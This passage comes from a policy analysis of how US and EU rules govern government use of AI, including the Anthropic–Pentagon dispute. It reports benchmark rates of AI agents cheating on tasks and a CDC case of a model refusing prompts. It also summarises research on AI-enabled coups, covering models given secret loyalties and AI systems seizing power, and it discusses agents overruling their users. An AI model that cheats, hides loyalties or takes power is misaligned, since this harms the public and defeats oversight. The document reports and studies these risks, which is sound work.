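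Neither memo covers AI in national-security systems, which have separate policies. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices, and neither they nor the Department of Defense has to list individual uses. The 2024 memo required agencies to publish totals for the uses they could not list, including how many affected rights or safety. Vought's memo does not require this, so the public now learns less about how many uses are left out.

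In civilian agencies, the chief AI officer who grants waivers must also promote the use of AI. The officer may look obstructive for delaying a popular project, and can cite the agency's operational needs to justify a waiver. The agency must report the waiver to OMB but does not need OMB's approval.

A new administration can also rewrite a memo without a vote in Congress. The Trump administration kept many of its predecessor's safeguards, which suggests they have some support in both parties. Congress has written the annual inventory into law, so OMB cannot abolish it on its own. The EU's deadlines are harder to change because Parliament and the Council must agree, although they agreed to change them in 2026.

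### Waivers and blanket deadlines compared

The American waiver and the EU's grace period give an agency similar relief in very different ways:

| | United States waiver | EU grace period for public authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No fixed end, but the agency must certify it every year | Ends in August 2030, or December 2030 for the migration databases |
| Reasons | The agency must explain in writing why the requirement would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations | The agency does not have to give any |
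| Publicity | The agency must publish a summary and its justification where law and policy allow | No public list of the systems that benefit |
| Who can contest it | The chief AI officer can revoke it; the memo gives the public no rights | An inspector or court could find that a system does not qualify, but nobody can challenge an agency's reasons |

The American waiver does more than the European grace period to make exemptions and the reasons for them public. If a European welfare agency needed a waiver to keep using an undocumented scoring model, claimants could at least learn that the model existed and what the agency considered too difficult. But an American agency could renew its waiver indefinitely, so the grace period is better at limiting how long an exemption lasts.

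Illinois can sue DHS under other laws, and Europeans can use data-protection law during a grace period, but neither can easily challenge the exemption itself. After 2030, however, an EU inspector will be able to order a public authority to withdraw a non-compliant system. In the United States, the agency itself must stop using such a system, and DHS did not publish an account of its safeguards until almost four months after its deadline.

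OMB's abandoned 2024 extension combined some advantages of both. For each system, an agency had to apply, explain why it could not comply, describe how it would reduce the risks in the meantime, and submit a plan to meet the requirements. OMB decided whether to grant the extension, which could last no more than a year. The memo did not expressly require agencies to publish these applications, and adding that requirement would have been a simple improvement.

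## Advanced AI models in government use

Governments now use many of the same general-purpose AI models as companies and the public. The same model can summarise an asylum interview, write software or look for weaknesses in a foreign computer network, depending on its instructions. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, began deploying Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, in April 2026. OMB's safeguards cover NASA's use of the model but not the NSA's.

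### Known uses in 2025 and 2026

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, and by January 2026 its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and announced agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million. That December it opened GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff, with a version of Google's Gemini.

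Civilian agencies gained access almost as quickly. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced that agencies could get ChatGPT or Claude for $1. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude that year and found that it refused some of its prompts, which Anthropic and the government then worked to fix. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, those with access included the Treasury, the State Department and Veterans Affairs.

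Britain's Home Office uses generative AI to help staff decide asylum claims. The French company Mistral has been building defence models, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

A model becomes an agent when its user gives it tools, such as access to a database or the ability to run programs, and lets it carry out a series of steps by itself. Outsiders know little about how much governments use agents. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their AI uses, and much of the public detail about military use of Claude comes from Anthropic's lawsuits.

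### The exclusions for national security and defence

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion covers contractors as well as armies and intelligence services. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble adds that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

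The exclusion in Article 2(3) does not extend to police work, so a counter-terrorism unit's systems could be excluded or covered. The government that runs the unit first decides which applies, and it may never have to defend that decision, because excluded systems do not appear in the EU register. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when it makes telephone companies hand over data. That ruling may help less here, since the exclusion applies whatever kind of body does the work.

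The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with more members than the EU, adopted its own AI convention in May 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Its national-security exemption is broader than the AI Act's because a country need not apply the convention to any activity "related to" protecting its national-security interests, even if the system has other uses. But such activities must still respect human-rights law and democratic institutions, a condition that Article 2(3) of the AI Act lacks.

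Intelligence services in Europe also remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body authorised it. The claimants had sued in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked details of the secret programme, and the case took eight years.

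### One model in a ministry and an intelligence service

Germany's interior ministry oversees both the federal asylum office and the domestic intelligence service. Suppose both agencies use the same language model, one to summarise asylum interviews and the other to search reports for threats. In Dari, one of Afghanistan's main languages, the word for "students" is also the name of the Taliban, and the model sometimes confuses the two meanings.

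The asylum tool is probably high-risk, so its provider would have to look for such errors once the requirements apply. The Act would not require the intelligence service to do so. If the service wrongly flagged an applicant and warned the asylum office, that secret warning could influence the decision. The applicant could appeal against a refusal but might never see the warning.

The Act's preamble deals with part of this problem. A supplier that sells one system for both civilian and security purposes must comply with the Act, although the intelligence service's use of the system remains exempt. A supplier can avoid having to comply by selling a separate edition that is used only for security work. In practice, such editions spread to other uses. Anthropic built Claude Gov for national-security users, and five months after the Pentagon began using it, the company agreed to offer it to the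 civilian executive branch, Congress and the courts. In the EU, the Act would have applied to those civilian uses.

Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models inside them. A developer that sells a model on the European market therefore has to document it, even if one of its customers is an intelligence service. It is less clear which rules apply to a model that a developer trains only for such a service.

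American state laws also focus on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Neither law regulates the agencies that use the models, and SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the catastrophic risks that developers must assess. These laws may reveal a dangerous fault in a model, but an agency could use a sound model to search everyone's messages without breaking either law.

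### How often agents cheat in tests

The security startup Gray Swan published results for 25 test scenarios in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), counting how often AI agents cheated on their tasks:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
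| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst of these models cheated almost eighty times as often as the best. An agency that picks a model on price alone could therefore get a far less trustworthy agent, even if it considers only one developer's models.

Nobody can calculate the number of bad government decisions from these rates, because an agency may run a special version of a model, give it different tools and have an official check its work. Its tasks may also offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. Even an agent that never cheats can misread a document, treat one group worse than another or carry out an unlawful instruction.

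Checks on real cases give better evidence about a particular deployment than the underlying model's scores on other tests. The high failure rate among the Home Office's asylum summaries is worrying however well the model scores elsewhere. A grace period lets an authority put off these checks.

### When an agency replaces the model

A grace period lets public authorities keep existing high-risk systems until August 2030, unless the design changes significantly. This suits fairly stable software, but a tool built on a general-purpose model may get a new model every few months. An agency that introduced a benefits assistant in November 2027 and replaced the model every four months would have made eight replacements by the deadline.

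These are some of the changes an agency might make to that assistant, which summarises claims for an official to decide:

| Change | Significant change in design? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier moves the same model to another data centre | Very unlikely | The summaries stay the same |
| The agency installs a newer model | Probably, unless tests show little difference | The model determines most of what the tool produces |
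| The agency lets the tool search tax records | Probably | New data brings new errors and privacy risks |
| The agency lets the tool suspend payments | Almost certainly | The official no longer decides |
| The agency asks for fraud warnings instead of summaries | Unclear | The purpose changes, but perhaps only one line of instructions does |

The case in the second row is the most common and the hardest to settle. If the new model behaves much like the old one, a supplier could reasonably argue that the design consists of the agency's screens, records and procedures, and that the model is a replaceable part. But a new model can make fewer errors overall and still make more for some people. Suppose 90% of claims are in German and 10% in Arabic. The old model leaves out something important in 5% of the German claims and 6% of the Arabic ones, and the new model does so in 2% and 9%. The overall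 error rate falls from 5.1% to 2.7%, but the rate for Arabic claims rises by half. A change like that affects compliance with the Act's requirements on accuracy and bias, so it should count as significant.

The dispute over changes of purpose is sharper when an official gives a general-purpose model new instructions, because typing a sentence can change the model's job, while ordinary software would need new code. If the instructions are stored in the tool and shape every answer, there is a good case for treating them as part of its design.

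An agency that gives a harmless tool a sensitive new task has a weaker claim to the grace period. Under Article 25 of the Act, whoever puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider. Suppose a welfare office has used a chatbot to draft letters since 2026 and starts using it to assess claims in 2028. The chatbot was in service before the requirements began, but it was not a high-risk system then, so the office should have to comply from the first claim it assesses.

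Article 96 requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, the term that the 2024 preamble equates with a significant change. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models contain one possible test, but it is used to determine who is responsible for a model and would suit a welfare tool poorly. Under that test, a company that modifies someone else's model is treated as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A little extra training can change whom a welfare tool flags, and connecting the tool to tax records takes no training.

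If every model replacement ends the grace period, most tools built on these models will lose it early, which is good for the people they affect. But agencies will also have a reason to keep an old model after a safer one is available, and they cannot always keep it. Constantin reports that in June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and that developers in India lost access overnight. A European agency that lost access this way would have to find a replacement at once, and might have to meet the high-risk requirements at the same time.

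The Pentagon's procedure for Claude suggests that testing every replacement is practical. According to undisputed evidence in the California case, a deployed Claude model stays fixed until a newly trained one replaces it. Before each replacement, the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested the new model's security and gave it tasks that imitated real work, then compared its answers with earlier results and with human ones. A welfare agency could likewise keep a set of old claims and run each new model on them before installing it. This would be cheaper than a full conformity assessment and would catch errors like those in the Arabic claims.

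### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its contractual restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans.

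On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk", a label Congress created mainly for hostile foreign suppliers. The Pentagon formally applied the label in early March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

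The government's case is about who should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, recalled a meeting in which the company suggested that officials call it for permission if they needed an exception. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

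Thayer (2026) puts the government's position more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI makes operations uncertain if it reserves control over lawful military uses. The argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. It justifies choosing another supplier, but it does not by itself explain why contractors should have to cut non-military commercial ties with Anthropic, as Hegseth's announcement demanded.

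The two courts reached opposite results:

| | District court, California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
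| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Any error was harmless, since Anthropic could respond later |
| Result | Set the label aside | Left the label in place |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that the Pentagon had dropped its original claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change or switch off a deployed model. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

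The appeals court, which ruled two to one, was more concerned with future versions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new model, and the judges observed that the Pentagon could not use AI that stayed "trapped in amber". They accepted that the company's intentions were noble but considered them legally irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception and objected that Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

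The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

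### Contracts as a substitute for oversight

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its limits on the Pentagon. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, and the March 2026 injunction did not require it to use Claude. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company.

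The limits were also hard to enforce while they lasted. Anthropic had no technical way to stop a forbidden use and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores. Like everyone else, the company would probably have learned of mass surveillance from a leak or a whistleblower.

A contract can still put a limit in writing, and the supplier can withdraw if it discovers a breach. Anthropic's refusal also made public a question that officials had been settling in private emails. But a company chooses terms to suit its values and business, and may trade them away, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions. The Americans whom the surveillance clause was meant to protect were not parties to the contract and could not have enforced it.

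The Pentagon's internal oversight of AI was weak. Its council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and in February 2026 only three of ten posts for responsible AI were filled, according to GAO findings relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That June, a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying models that soldiers depend on. This protects operations from sudden changes but gives suppliers less influence over how their models behave.

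A European company would not be in a stronger position. Constantin notes that the AI Act excludes military systems, so a laboratory that refused a military use could rely only on its contract and would have no regulator to appeal to. Whichever company supplies the model, the lasting remedy for mass surveillance is a law that defines what the state may collect and a body with the clearance to inspect it.

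### Officials who refuse unlawful orders

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders slowly and reluctantly, and members of parliament got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the vote partly to the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

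Today even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the state, and those people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader would need far fewer willing humans if AI systems could do the same work. Their argument concerns future systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attacks. A forum summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and says one could also happen in established democracies.

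Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI would raise the risk of a coup. Leaders could make a government's AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law or the institution. Someone with access to a model's training could give the model a secret loyalty that ordinary tests would miss. A small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself, leaving others without comparable means to resist. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI that assists coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to powerful systems.

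One objection is that seizing a country takes physical force, and armies will need people for many tasks for years to come. A plotter would also have to rely on AI that might pursue its own aims. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a coup attempt would make it much easier for these systems to take power themselves, since the plotter could hardly use humans to keep them in check. That is a reason not to attempt one, but not every leader who attempts a coup will weigh the risk sensibly.

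Most people obey routine orders, so human refusal is easy to overrate as a safeguard. Australian officials ran Robodebt for more than four years after government lawyers had questioned its legality, and Dutch tax staff kept demanding ruinous repayments. But some insiders in both countries objected, left records and later testified, which helped establish what had happened. A benefits agency that replaced such employees with obedient software would lose these witnesses as well as the occasional refusal, and this could happen long before AI is capable of staging a coup.

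### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their users order otherwise. They call an agent that serves its user loyally but ignores the law an "AI henchman". Human officials have a reason to refuse illegal orders because they risk prison if they break the law. An AI agent is not deterred by prison, so its designers would have to build in the refusal. O'Keefe and colleagues consider law-following design especially important for agents that exercise government power.

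Robodebt shows both the appeal of law-following AI agents and the main difficulty with them. Such an agent, told to average a year's earnings, might have refused, or at least recorded an objection for an auditor to find. But the department maintained that averaging was lawful, and some tribunal members accepted it. An agent that deferred to the department's lawyers would therefore have sent the debt letters, while one that overruled them would be making legal decisions that belong to courts and could obstruct a legitimate programme if it was wrong.

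As a workable compromise, agents could refuse only clear and serious violations, such as using force against a parliament, and pass doubtful cases to a human outside the chain of command. This could have brought the 2014 legal doubts about Robodebt to someone with a reason to act on them, though it would not have stopped the scheme on the first day.

A law-following agent also depends on whoever controls its training. A government that can retrain a model can remove its refusals, and an agent that appears to act lawfully could still have a secret loyalty. If legislators change the law, the agent will follow the new one. After the EU amended the Europol Regulation in 2022, such an agent at Europol would have kept using the data that the EDPS had ordered Europol to delete.

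In the United States, the reasoning of the Washington appeals court creates a further obstacle to agents that refuse only illegal orders. Such an agent is compatible in principle with a contract for "all lawful uses". But the court held that a supplier can be a security risk if it may train a model not to perform functions that the Pentagon considers authorised, whatever the supplier's motive. A company that taught its model to refuse orders the Pentagon believed to be legal could therefore be labelled a security risk, as Anthropic was. Congress could prevent this by requiring such refusals in the agents that the government buys, and by letting a court decide which orders they cover.
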